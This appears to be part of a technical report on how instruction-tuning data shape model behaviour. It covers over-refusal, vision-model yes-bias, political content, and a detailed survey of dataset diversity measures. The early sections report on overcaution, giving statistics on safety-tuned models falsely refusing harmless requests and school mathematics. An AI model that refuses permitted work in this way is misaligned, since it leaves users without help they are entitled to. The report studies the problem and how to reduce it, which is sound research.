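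| Test | Before | With Alpaca | With look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests refused (Koala) | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| Harmless look-alikes refused (JailbreakBench) | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| School mathematics refused (GSM8K) | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 86% | 1% | 8% |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 85% | 0% | 2% |

The look-alikes prevented many false refusals, with a modest loss of safety. In Xue and colleagues' own figures, this model refused more often after training than before on every harmless test, although they write that their method brings refusals below the starting level.

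The Alpaca column also looks oddly bad. A model trained on 22,000 helpful answers shouldn't refuse nearly every school mathematics problem, and Bianchi and colleagues saw nothing similar with a comparable mix. Something else in the setup, such as how the training weighted the two kinds of data, may have made the general data less effective than usual. The results with reinforcement learning are easier to believe. The model trained with Alpaca refused no mathematics problems and 7% of general requests, but it refused 67% of the harmless JailbreakBench prompts, compared with 18% for the model trained with look-alikes. The look-alikes weakened safety more in that setting, where the model trained with them answered 25% of SORRY-Bench requests, compared with 8% for the Alpaca model.

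A further test provides the best evidence that similarity matters. When the researchers replaced the look-alikes in the training data with looser rewordings, refusals of general requests rose from 21% to 55% with moderately loose versions and 60% with very loose ones. The share of harmful requests answered fell from 8% to about 4%. Training on close look-alikes therefore makes the model refuse a narrower range of requests, so it answers more harmless ones but also a few more harmful ones.

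Several groups now build such prompts in bulk. For *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) generated 16,000 harmless prompts that seem harmful, using one model to write them and another to judge whether they were really unsafe. They report that fine-tuning on the training portion substantially reduced needless refusals without making models less safe. Of the 29 models they tested on a held-out set, GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with fewer than half of the prompts, and DeepSeek-R1 with 88%. These models are now old, and the researchers kept a prompt only if at least one model had refused it during generation, so the rates are a poor measure of how often people met false refusals in ordinary use.

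How many harmless look-alikes to add is still a matter of trial and error. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) tried 15 combinations of safety examples and examples meant to prevent over-refusal, and settled on 1,200 of each. That ratio was chosen on a validation set for one setup, and a service that gets many medical or security questions might need far more harmless look-alikes.

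### The same prompts with different refusals

Changing the responses can also reduce false refusals, without changing the prompts or their shares. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, mixed 256 of Bianchi and colleagues' safety examples with 1,024 from Alpaca. Most of the safety responses began with a stock sentence such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" and then gave reasons. The researchers made versions with the stock sentence moved or removed, and trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each.

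| Safety responses in training | Harmless look-alikes answered (XSTest) | Harmful requests answered (MaliciousInstruct) |
|---|---|---|
| Stock sentence, then reasons | 39% | 2% |
| Reasons, then stock sentence | 60% | 4% |
| Stock sentence only | 48% | 2% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 6% |
| Reasons that name the requested act | 80% | 5% |

Dropping the stock sentence raised the share of harmless prompts answered from 39% to 71%. Mistral 7B improved similarly, from 49% to 75%. The models complied slightly more often with the plainly harmful requests in the table. But on four tests of attempts to get past a model's safeguards, Llama's average barely changed, going from 21% to 20%.

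A plausible explanation is that the stock refusal fits any alarming prompt, so a model trained on it can predict "Sorry, but I can't" from a single frightening word. To predict a specific reason such as "Counterfeiting money is illegal", the model has to use the content of the prompt, because that sentence makes sense only after a request about counterfeiting. The 256 examples contain many different prompts but essentially one opening for the response, and that lack of variety seems to have caused a good part of the false refusals.

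### Why vision models said yes

Early models for text and images erred in the opposite direction, agreeing too readily. When asked about a dog in a picture without one, they often confirmed it was there and described what it was doing. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning*, traced this to training data made almost entirely of positive instructions, which ask about things the image shows. A model can do well on such data by always accepting the prompt's premise.

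In one of their comparisons, LLaVA-13B said "yes" to practically every question on POPE, a test that asks whether an object is in an image. The right answer is "yes" half the time, so a model that always says "yes" gets 50% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.67. LLaVA-13B scored 50% and 0.66 on all three versions of the test.

To fill the gap, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 write a dataset of 400,000 instructions, called LRV-Instruction, that includes negative ones of three kinds:

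- instructions about things that aren't in the image
- instructions about things that are there but with the wrong attributes, such as a woman in different clothes
- instructions that contain false facts, such as a wrong name or date.

They then varied the ratio of positive to negative instructions in training and measured the accuracy of the model's "yes" or "no" answers on each kind separately.

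| Positive : negative in training | Accuracy on positive | Accuracy on negative |
|---|---|---|
| Positive only | – | under 10% |
| 2:1 | 95% | 50–59% |
| 1:1 | 92% | 80–89% |
| 1:2 | 87% | 80–89% |
| Negative only | 10% | at least 90% |

The training mix clearly shifted the model's default answer, since the model trained only on negatives said "no" almost as indiscriminately as the one trained only on positives said "yes". Liu and colleagues conclude that equal numbers of each work best. But accuracy on positive instructions fell each time the share of negatives rose, so the best ratio for a product depends on how often its users ask about things that aren't there.

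Two vision-language models trained on LRV-Instruction also improved on MME, a benchmark they hadn't trained for. The better one, mPLUG-Owl, went from 55% to 78% accuracy on questions whose answer is "no" and from 62% to 69% on those whose answer is "yes". Accuracy on the "yes" questions should have fallen if the negative examples had only made the model more likely to answer "no". The new data also covered more tasks than the old, which probably accounts for part of the gain.

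The gains were much smaller when the absent object was a likely one. On the version of POPE that asks about random absent objects, mPLUG-Owl's accuracy rose from 52% to 86%. On the version that asks about objects that usually appear alongside what is in the picture, it rose only from 60% to 65%. That accuracy and the matching F1 score of 0.73 imply that the trained model still answered "yes" for roughly two thirds of these absent objects. Forks often appear beside plates, for example, and training on an even mix of answers does little to correct a learned association between such objects.

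A later survey, *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), also attributes models' consistent "Yes" answers to mostly positive instruction data, and it lists negative examples among the remedies. *Prescribing the Right Remedy* (2024) also says the negative samples teach models to answer "No" to misleading instructions.

Tool use could go wrong in the same way. Suppose every training example that offers a model a calculator also uses it. The model then has no examples of answering directly when a calculator is available, so it may call the calculator to add two and two. The image results come from a different kind of task, but if they carry over, adding examples with an unneeded tool should reduce these calls, and adding too many should make the model fail to use tools it needs.

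### Political content in open training data

Political opinions are harder to trace because few instructions ask for them outright. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, used language models to classify samples from six open datasets as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. They left out the parts devoted to code and mathematics. These are the results for Olmo 3:

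| Olmo 3 data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| SFT | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| Preference tuning | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

The SFT data contain less political material than the pretraining data, but that material is far more one-sided. In validation, the classifier missed left-leaning texts more often than right-leaning ones, so the true ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning texts may be even higher.

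To compare training data with model behaviour, the researchers scored both on eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state. A dataset's score for an issue was the number of documents supporting it minus the number opposing it, divided by the sum of the two. They scored the models on their answers to 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, using 72 versions of each statement and 30 answers per version. The pretrained Olmo 3 model's scores correlated at 0.92 with those of its main pretraining data, and its scores after SFT correlated at 0.96 with those of the SFT data.

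These correlations are high, but each is based on eight points, and the confidence interval for the pretrained model runs from 0.62 to 0.99. A more basic problem is that they can't establish which dataset shaped a model's opinions. The pretraining datasets of three unrelated models had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, and all six datasets leaned the same way on every issue, so a model's opinions would match data it wasn't trained on about as well as its own.

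The pretrained Olmo 3 already leaned in the same direction as the later versions, though its answers were less consistent, so the 6-to-1 ratio in the SFT data did not create the lean. The ratio may have strengthened it, since the stance in the SFT data was significantly stronger than in the pretraining data on five of the eight issues. But learning to answer questions also makes a model express its existing leanings more clearly. Ceron and colleagues cite earlier studies that deliberately trained models towards particular political views and made them slightly less left-leaning.

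Any reference distribution for political content is itself a political choice, so they argue for publishing what the data contain rather than including equal numbers of left- and right-leaning texts.

### Swapping the instruction sets

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) provide the strongest evidence that fine-tuning only modifies what a model acquired in pretraining, in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They studied 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement also found in people. To test for one of these, anchoring, they asked a model what percentage of a budget to allocate, and in one version they first asked whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. The bias score is the difference between the model's average answers with and without that first question, scaled to lie between −1 and 1.

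The experiment went as follows:

1. The researchers took two pretrained models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, whose instruction-tuned versions show different biases.
2. They fine-tuned each model on both instruction sets, its own and the other model's. OLMo's set, Tulu 2, consists of conversations, while T5's, Flan, consists of language research tasks.
3. They repeated each of the four combinations with three random seeds.
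4. They described each resulting model by its list of bias scores and checked whether the models grouped better by pretrained model or by instruction set.

The fine-tuned models grouped better by pretrained model than by instruction set. The silhouette score, which measures how much closer each model is to its own group than to the other, was 0.104 for grouping by pretrained model, 0.028 for grouping by instruction set and 0.014 for random grouping. The researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned on two shared datasets.

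A silhouette score can go up to 1, so even the grouping by pretraining was loose. When the researchers used scores for individual scenarios instead of averages, grouping by instruction set was also significantly better than chance, so the instruction data did have some effect. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, and the experiment doesn't separate those differences from pretraining. This is less of a problem when comparing Llama 2 with Mistral, which are the same size and similar in design.

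The scores before fine-tuning complicate the claim that the biases come from pretraining. On one measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, both pretrained models scored close to zero. After their original instruction tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When the researchers swapped the instruction sets, the scores of most copies kept the same sign. Pretraining thus seems to have determined the direction of the bias, but instruction tuning was needed to bring it out.

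This is consistent with the refusal and yes-answer experiments, given how the datasets differed. Nobody designed Tulu 2 and Flan to differ on anchoring or belief bias, so swapping them tests only incidental differences. The safety and image experiments changed the examples of the behaviour they measured, and the models' behaviour changed to match. An equivalent political experiment would fine-tune one pretrained model on several versions of the same instruction set, with different ratios of left- to right-leaning answers, and test each resulting model on the same 239 statements. Ceron and colleagues leave experiments of this kind to future work.

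## How diversity measures are computed

Researchers found most of the skews described so far by searching for something specific, such as a word, a refusal or an answer of "yes". Diversity measures instead summarize a whole dataset in one number. Some compare the words in the examples, while others compare categories, embeddings or the effect each example would have on a model. Any of them can give a high score to a dataset with an obvious gap.

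### Words

The type-token ratio is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. It falls as a text gets longer, because common words recur. Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, therefore took 30 random tokens from each of the $N$ examples, counted the different ones ($u_i$) and averaged the ratios:

$$\text{TTR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{u_i}{30}.$$

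A related measure, vocd-D, computes the type-token ratio for samples of several lengths $k$ and finds the value of $D$ for which the curve $\frac{D}{k}\left(\sqrt{1+2k/D}-1\right)$ best fits those ratios. A higher $D$ means a richer vocabulary.

Both measures take little computation, but neither compares one example with another. Yang and colleagues found that a dataset of 10,000 copies of a single example had a type-token ratio of 0.887, slightly higher than the 0.870 for 10,000 different examples.

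Distinct-$n$ avoids this problem by pooling the whole dataset. It divides the number of different $n$-grams (runs of $n$ consecutive words) by the total number of $n$-grams. In set C, all 1,000 prompts open with "Write a short paragraph about". If each prompt has ten words, it contains nine two-word runs, four of which lie inside the shared opening. At most 5,004 of the 9,000 runs can then be different, so distinct-2 is at most 0.56, a limit that doesn't apply to sets A and B. The ratio also falls as a dataset grows, because pairs such as "of the" keep recurring, so it is only useful for comparing datasets of similar size.

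Self-BLEU compares each text with all the others. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many of a text's $n$-grams also appear in a set of reference texts, and self-BLEU uses the rest of the dataset as the references:

$$\text{Self-BLEU}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{BLEU}(x_i,\ \text{all other texts}).$$

A higher Self-BLEU score means more repetition. In a ten-word prompt from set C, the shared opening guarantees matches for 5 of 10 single words, 4 of 9 pairs, 3 of 8 triples and 2 of 7 runs of four. BLEU takes the geometric mean of these fractions, 0.39, so set C scores at least that much even if its prompts share nothing else. Self-BLEU requires a lot of computation, because 10,000 texts require about 100 million comparisons. In a large dataset, almost any short phrase also appears somewhere else, so the score can be high even when no two prompts are alike.

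File compression offers a cheaper way to find shared material. Jiao and Xiong (2026), in *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals*, compress all the examples together and divide the result by the total size of the examples compressed one at a time:

$$\text{CR}=\frac{|\text{zlib}(x_1x_2\cdots x_N)|}{\sum_i|\text{zlib}(x_i)|}.$$

A value near 1 means that the examples share little, and a lower value means more repetition. In *From Macro to Micro*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) instead divide original size by compressed size. Their ratio rises with repetition, although they write in a table that it rises with diversity, which seems to be a mistake. Reordering a dataset can change its score because the compression program zlib searches only about the previous 32,000 characters for repeated text. If two identical examples of 40,000 characters follow each other, zlib can't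 use the first to shorten the second.

Li and colleagues also compute the entropy of the dataset's token distribution. Copying every example ten times or shuffling all the words doesn't change this entropy. To select data, they count the distinct mid-frequency tokens in the responses. They leave out tokens that occur more than 500 times, which are mostly function words, and those that occur fewer than ten times, which tend to be names, loanwords or typos.

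All these measures treat different wording as different content. "How do I undo my last commit?" and "What's the git command for reverting a change?" are nearly the same request but share almost no words. Random strings of letters would get almost perfect scores on most of these measures.

### Categories

*Self-Instruct* used a simple category-based measure, counting main verbs and their objects. These counts can be summarized as an effective number of verb-object pairs. Set C has an effective number of 1, because every prompt asks the model to write a paragraph. Replacing the prompts' opening with 20 equally common paraphrases, such as "Compose a brief passage on", could raise the effective number to 20 without changing what the prompts ask for. The method also leaves out prompts that don't have a main verb with an object.

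Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *#InsTag*, used a language model to describe each request in more detail. They gave ChatGPT a few examples and had it write tags for the intentions in each query, with a short explanation of every tag. They didn't give it a fixed list to choose from, so it produced more than 100,000 different tags for a collection of open instruction datasets. The researchers merged these in four steps:

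1. They dropped every tag that appeared fewer than 20 times, which left 8,541.
2. They removed differences in capitalization, punctuation and word endings, so that "Information Retrieval" and "information_retrieval" became one tag. This left 7,157.
3. They clustered embeddings of the tags and merged those with similar meanings, such as "request for information" and "specific information request". This left 6,587.
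4. They searched for tags that almost always occurred together, such as "mathematics" and "math problem", and used the resulting 1,772 rules to turn such groups into single tags.

The paper reports a final vocabulary of about 6,600 tags. GPT-4 judged all the tags correct for 96.1% of 2,000 queries, and judged that 86.6% of 2,000 tags kept the same meaning across queries. People found no errors by majority vote, but they checked only 40 cases.

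If $T(q)$ is the set of tags on query $q$ and $\mathcal{T}$ is the full vocabulary, the two InsTag measures for a dataset $D$ are

$$\text{diversity}=\frac{\left|\bigcup_{q\in D}T(q)\right|}{|\mathcal{T}|},\qquad \text{complexity}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{q\in D}|T(q)| .$$

Diversity is the fraction of all tags that appear at least once in a dataset, and complexity is the average number of tags per query. Mathematics datasets had low diversity but fairly high complexity, because each problem combined several tags from a narrow range.

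In this report's terms, InsTag's diversity score measures coverage. It ignores how common each tag is, so in a dataset with one query about tax and 10,000 about cooking, the tax tag adds as much to the score as the cooking tag. The score also tends to rise with the size of the dataset. The frequency filter removes rare tags from the vocabulary, so if a kind of request appeared only 19 times in the original collection, a dataset can leave it out and still get a perfect score. Tagging takes a model call for every query, though Lu and colleagues also trained a smaller model, InsTagger, that can tag queries locally.

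Clustering groups examples into categories without naming them. To compute partition entropy, one embeds a large pool of examples, divides the pool into $K$ clusters, and calculates the entropy of the shares of a dataset's examples that fall in each cluster.

Yang and colleagues used 1,000 clusters and a pool of about 396,000 examples. A random 10,000 examples scored 9.80. The maximum with natural logarithms would be $\ln 1000\approx6.9$, so they must have used base-2 logarithms, and the score corresponds to an effective number of $2^{9.80}\approx890$ clusters. The 10,000 examples with the greatest total distance from all the others scored only 6.52, or 92 clusters, about the same as 100 random examples copied 100 times each (6.50). The most distant examples were apparently outliers of a few kinds.

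Partition entropy doesn't measure repetition inside a cluster. With 5,000 examples that each appeared twice, the score was still 9.72. The score also depends on $K$, just as an effective number of subjects depends on how finely one divides them.

### Distances between embeddings

Measures based on embeddings usually start from cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The cosine distance $d$ is 1 minus the similarity. Mean pairwise distance averages it over all pairs of the $n$ examples:

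$$\text{MPD}=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}d(x_i,x_j).$$

Averaging the pairwise distances among 10,000 examples requires about 50 million distances, which a modern processor can handle easily. The main problem is that the average levels off as the number of kinds of example grows. If a large dataset contains $k$ equally common kinds that are completely unlike one another, the mean distance is about $1-1/k$, which is 0.90 for 10 kinds, 0.95 for 20 and 0.99 for 100. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, criticize the measure for becoming less sensitive in this way.

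Nearest-neighbour distance averages only the distance from each example to the one most like it:

$$\text{NN}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\min_{j\neq i}d(x_i,x_j).$$

It is high when every example is unlike all the rest. A single exact copy reduces an example's contribution to zero, however unusual the example is. Garbled text can raise the score, because it resembles nothing else in the dataset. (The names of these measures are confusing. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, list this one as Chamfer distance, and found that "Remote-Clique" means the sum of pairwise distances in one paper and their mean in another.)

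Facility location measures how well a dataset $X$ represents a larger pool $P$. The name comes from the problem of placing warehouses so that every customer has one nearby. Yang and colleagues write it as a distance to minimize:

$$\text{FL}_{\text{distance}}=\sum_{p\in P}\min_{x\in X}d(p,x).$$

But their selection method and their reported scores use the other common form, a similarity to maximize:

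$$\text{FL}_{\text{similarity}}=\sum_{p\in P}\max_{x\in X}\text{sim}(p,x).$$

With cosine distance, the two forms always add up to the number of examples in the pool, so they rank datasets identically, except that a higher score is better in one and a lower score is better in the other. Extra copies in $X$ don't change the score. Because the pool is the reference, the measure is useful when the pool matches real use and misleading otherwise. If one in 1,000 requests in the pool is about self-harm, a dataset that omits the subject loses at most 0.1% of the maximum score.

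Two other measures describe how widely the embeddings spread. Cluster inertia is the sum of squared distances from the examples to the centres of their clusters, $\sum_j\sum_{x\in C_j}\lVert x-\mu_j\rVert^2$, where $\mu_j$ is the centre of cluster $C_j$. Yang and colleagues used 200 clusters, so a dataset of 100 very different examples, each copied 100 times, scored zero because every distinct example could have its own cluster. Radius is the geometric mean of the embeddings' standard deviations along each dimension, and copying examples has little effect on it.

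The log-determinant, $\log\det K$, measures the volume that the embeddings span, where $K$ is the matrix of similarities between all pairs of examples. For two examples with similarity $s$, the determinant is $1-s^2$, which is 1 when $s=0$, 0.19 when $s=0.9$ and 0.02 when $s=0.99$. One exact duplicate in the dataset makes the determinant zero and its logarithm minus infinity. With cosine similarity, the same thing happens whenever there are more examples than embedding dimensions, unless one adds a small correction to the matrix. Computing the determinant for $n$ examples takes time proportional to $n^3$.

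### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng designed the Vendi score to extend the effective number to data without categories. It starts from the same similarity matrix $K$, with ones on the diagonal, and uses the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $K/n$:

$$\text{Vendi}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Big).$$

The eigenvalues are never negative and add up to 1, so they can be treated as shares. Each one is roughly the share of the dataset that lies along one independent direction.

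Take four examples. If all are completely different, $K$ has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The eigenvalues of $K/4$ are four quarters, the entropy is $\ln 4$, and the score is 4. If two are identical and the other two differ from everything, the eigenvalues are $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac14$, $\tfrac14$ and 0. The entropy is

$$\tfrac12\ln2+2\times\tfrac14\ln4=1.040,$$

and the score is $e^{1.040}=2.83$. It is below 3 because one of the three kinds makes up half the dataset. If all four are identical, the eigenvalues are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the score is 1.

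Partial similarity gives values in between. If the matching pair in the second case has a similarity of 0.9 instead of 1, the score is 3.12. The next table compares the measures on such examples and on a set made of two identical pairs. For facility location, the pool is the four different examples.

| Measure | All different | Two identical, two others | Two identical pairs | All identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
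| Mean pairwise distance | 1 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Facility location (similarity) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Log-determinant | 0 | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ |
| Vendi score | 4 | 2.83 | 2 | 1 |

The Vendi score also reflects whether features vary independently. Recall the dataset in which each of ten subjects came with its own form of request. Suppose that similarity is 1 when two prompts share both subject and form, ½ when they share one, and 0 otherwise. The Vendi score of that dataset is 10, and it rises to 18.7 if the dataset mixes subjects and forms freely. The mean pairwise distance is about 0.90 in both cases. (An effective number of combinations would give 10 and 100, because it treats prompts that share only a subject as completely different.)

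In general, the calculation takes time proportional to $n^3$. If the similarities are dot products of $d$-dimensional embeddings, a $d\times d$ matrix gives the same nonzero eigenvalues in time proportional to $d^2n$, which is practical for large datasets. But the score then can't exceed $d$, however many examples there are.

Embeddings also tend to give unrelated texts some similarity. If 1,000 examples all had a similarity of 0.5 to one another, the Vendi score would be about 63. Vendi scores are therefore comparable only when they come from the same embedding model. An "effective number" of 63 also doesn't mean the dataset has 63 recognizable kinds of prompt.

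Pasarkar and Dieng (2023), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, extend the score to a family with an adjustable order $q$:

$$\text{Vendi}_q=\Big(\sum_i\lambda_i^{\,q}\Big)^{1/(1-q)}.$$

The original score is the limit as $q$ approaches 1. Lower orders give more weight to rare kinds. For set B, where one subject has 910 prompts and nine have ten each, measuring similarity by subject gives scores of 10 at order 0, 3.4 at order 0.5, 1.65 at order 1 and 1.2 at order 2. A developer who cares about rare requests might prefer a low order.

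Yang and colleagues used order 0.5 and reported scores in the millions for datasets of 10,000 examples, which is impossible for an effective number. They seem to have left out the division by $n$ before taking eigenvalues. Dividing their scores by 10,000 gives 1.1 for one example copied 10,000 times and 50 for 100 examples copied 100 times, about what one would expect. The mistake doesn't affect their rankings, since all the datasets were the same size.

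### NovelSum

Yang and colleagues proposed NovelSum to combine the strengths of several distance measures. It adds up how much each example differs from the rest of the dataset:

$$\text{NovelSum}=\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}\left(\frac{1}{r_i(j)}\right)^{\alpha}\sigma(x_j)^{\beta}\,d(x_i,x_j),\qquad \sigma(x_j)=\Big(\sum_{k\le K}\delta_k(x_j)\Big)^{-1}.$$

Here $r_i(j)$ is the rank of $x_j$ among the neighbours of $x_i$, with 1 for the nearest, and $\delta_k(x_j)$ is the distance from $x_j$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the whole pool. The main experiments use $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0.5$ and $K=10$.

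In a plain sum of distances, a near-duplicate has little effect on the score because thousands of unrelated examples outweigh it. The proximity weight, $1/r_i(j)$, corrects this by giving closer neighbours more weight. In a dataset of 10,000, the nearest neighbour gets about 10% of the total weight and the ten nearest get 30%, compared with 0.01% for the nearest in a plain sum. Unlike nearest-neighbour distance, NovelSum also counts neighbours beyond the nearest, so an example with one exact copy still contributes to the score.

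The density factor, $\sigma(x_j)$, lengthens distances in crowded parts of the pool. Mathematics problems or pieces of code can have similar embeddings and still teach different things, so raw distances undervalue them. If typical neighbours are 0.05 apart among mathematics problems and 0.2 apart among travel questions, the raw density factor is four times as large for mathematics. With $\beta=0.5$, a given distance between mathematics problems counts twice as much as the same distance between travel questions.

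The outer sum then adds up every example's contribution. The published values are much smaller than this sum would be, so the researchers must have rescaled them.

The researchers first tested the formula on 150 points in a plane, selecting 20 of them in three ways. One selection came mostly from two tight clusters, another used points as far apart as possible, and the third was spread out but took more points from dense areas. The plain sum of distances scored the clustered and density-based selections about equally. Adding the proximity weight corrected this but ranked the far-apart selection highest, and adding the density factor then moved the density-based selection to the top. The researchers had decided beforehand that it should rank first, so the simulation only confirms that the formula works as designed.

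Their tests with duplicates are more informative. Every dataset in this table has 10,000 examples, and the columns show how many were distinct. The Vendi scores have already been divided by 10,000.

| Measure | 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0 | 0.634 | 0.630 | 0.634 | 0.634 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.606 |
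| Facility location, in 100,000s | 1.25 | 2.52 | 2.83 | 2.97 | 2.99 |
| Vendi score, order 0.5 | 1.1 | 50 | 299 | 992 | 1,610 |
| NovelSum | 0 | 0.461 | 0.587 | 0.656 | 0.675 |

Mean pairwise distance gives the same score to 100 examples copied 100 times each as to 10,000 different examples. Nearest-neighbour distance is no higher for 5,000 distinct examples than for 100. The other three measures rise steadily as the number of distinct examples grows, and the Vendi score changes most.

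Computing NovelSum takes time proportional to $n^2\log n$, or about ten seconds for 10,000 examples on one GPU once the embeddings exist. The pool needs deduplication first, because duplicates can distort the score. If a bot sent the same prompt more than ten times, each copy's ten nearest neighbours are at distance zero, and calculating the density factor means dividing by zero. Near-duplicates give very large factors instead, which makes a region full of bot traffic look rich in information.

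### Gradients

Gradient-based measures compare the parameter changes that examples would cause, since two prompts can look different and still teach a model the same thing. If a model takes a small training step on example $z$, its loss on another example $z'$ falls by an amount roughly proportional to the dot product of their gradients, $\nabla\ell(z)\cdot\nabla\ell(z')$. Examples with similar gradients therefore have largely the same effect in training.

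Jung, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Prismatic Synthesis*, use this idea in a measure called G-Vendi:

1. They run each prompt and response through a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and compute the gradient of the loss.
2. They scale every gradient to length 1, so that only its direction matters.
3. They compress the gradients from about half a billion numbers to 1,024 with a random projection, which approximately preserves the products between them.
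4. They take the Vendi score of the results.

They also built a case that fools the ordinary Vendi score. Both of the datasets in it contain mathematics problems that a model wrote by imitating seed problems and adopting a persona, such as a particular profession. DiverseReason came from 10,000 seeds and only 100 personas, so it had many ways of reasoning and few settings. DiversePersona came from 100 seeds and 10,000 personas. These are the scores for samples of 10,000 problems:

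| Dataset | Vendi score with embeddings | G-Vendi |
|---|---|---|
| DiverseReason | 22.0 | 63.2 |
| DiversePersona | 24.5 | 51.9 |

Changing a problem's setting produced a higher diversity score when measured with embeddings, while changing the solution method produced a higher score with G-Vendi, which uses gradients. G-Vendi's ranking was the right one for training a model to reason.

Computing G-Vendi takes a forward and a backward pass for every example, though only through a small model. It also needs the responses, so it can't measure a set of prompts alone. A wrong or garbled response may produce an unusual gradient and raise the score, which is a reason to compare only datasets of similar quality, as Jung and colleagues did.

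Jiao and Xiong use gradient diversity for another purpose. Developers often estimate the value of a group of examples by scoring each one separately and averaging the scores, and the researchers wanted to know when this goes wrong. Their measure is the variance of the gradients $g_z$ around the group's mean gradient $g_G$:

$$\sigma_G^2=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{z\in G}\lVert g_z-g_G\rVert^2 .$$

The averaged score provably differs from the effect of one training step on the whole group by at most $\tfrac12\beta\eta^2\sigma_G^2$, where $\eta$ is the step size, $\beta$ is an upper bound on the curvature of the loss, and $\sigma_G^2$ is the variance of the gradients in the group. For example, suppose a model has one parameter $\theta = 0$ and loss $\tfrac12\theta^2$, and two training examples have gradients of +1 and −1. A step on either example alone raises the loss by $\tfrac12\eta^2$, so the pair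 is harmful according to the averaged score. A step on both together leaves the loss unchanged because the gradients cancel. The difference of $\tfrac12\eta^2$ equals the bound, since $\beta$ and $\sigma_G^2$ are both 1.

In experiments on synthetic data for pretraining and reinforcement learning, this measure predicted the gap better than the Vendi score, compression or distinct $n$-grams. The rank correlations were between 0.58 and 0.63. Using gradients from a random tenth of each group worked almost as well as using the whole group. High diversity here means that a group needs closer examination, not that it is good training data.

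For these experiments, Jiao and Xiong also describe a version that scales the gradients to length 1 and takes 1 minus their mean cosine similarity. This is the mean pairwise distance between gradients, so it has that measure's weakness with duplicates.

### The measures applied to sets A, B and C

The three sets of 1,000 prompts show why one number is rarely enough to describe diversity. The figures in the table are for ten-word prompts. Similarity by subject is 1 if two prompts share a subject and 0 otherwise. Similarity by opening is calculated on the assumption that no two openings in sets A and B are alike.

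| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible distinct-2 | 1 | 1 | 0.56 |
| Lowest possible self-BLEU | 0 | 0 | 0.39 |
| Subjects covered | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Mean pairwise distance, by subject | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| Vendi score, by subject | 10 | 1.65 | 10 |
| Vendi score, by opening | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Vendi score, half subject and half opening | 194 | 80 | 5.3 |

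Subject measures distinguish B from A, and wording measures distinguish C from A. The last row averages the two kinds of similarity, so it reflects both problems. But the equal weights are arbitrary, and a developer who saw only the score of 5.3 would not know whether to add subjects or vary the wording. Reporting the separate scores as well is more useful.

None of these numbers shows that set B is the best match for the tax assistant described earlier. Facility location could show this if the pool consisted of real requests and the embeddings distinguished between requests on the same subject. B has 910 prompts on the main subject and A has 100, so B would probably contain a closer match for most real requests.

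### The embedding decides what counts as different

The similarities in that table came from explicit rules. In practice, similarities come from an embedding model, whose training determines which differences between texts it represents. In *emb-diversity*, Su, Velayuthan and colleagues (2026) present a tool that makes the choice of model explicit. The user picks an embedding model, or a ready-made option for meaning or style, and the tool computes any of 22 diversity measures.

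| Computed from | Number of measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Distances between pairs | 10 | mean pairwise distance, nearest-neighbour distance |
| A graph that links the examples | 3 | graph entropy, length of the minimum spanning tree |
| The similarity matrix | 4 | Vendi score, log-determinant |
| A projection onto two or three dimensions | 2 | entropy over a grid, volume of the convex hull |
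| Statistics of the vectors | 3 | cluster inertia, radius |

To show what the choice of embedding does, they compared 826 essays by people with 826 by language models on the same questions.

| Measure | Meaning, people | Meaning, models | Style, people | Style, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendi score | 89.0 | 83.8 | 3.3 | 1.57 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.825 | 0.824 | 0.348 | 0.089 |

With the embeddings for meaning, the two collections are about equally diverse, as one would expect from essays on the same questions. With the embeddings for style, the models' essays are far more alike. Someone who checked synthetic instruction data only for meaning could therefore miss a uniform style. (The scores for meaning and style come from different embedding models, so 89.0 and 3.3 are not comparable.)

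The Vendi score works on any data that can be turned into vectors. In another test, two to five speakers took turns reading the same 327 sentences, and the researchers embedded the recordings with a model that identifies voices. The score rose from 12.6 with two speakers to 26.5 with five.

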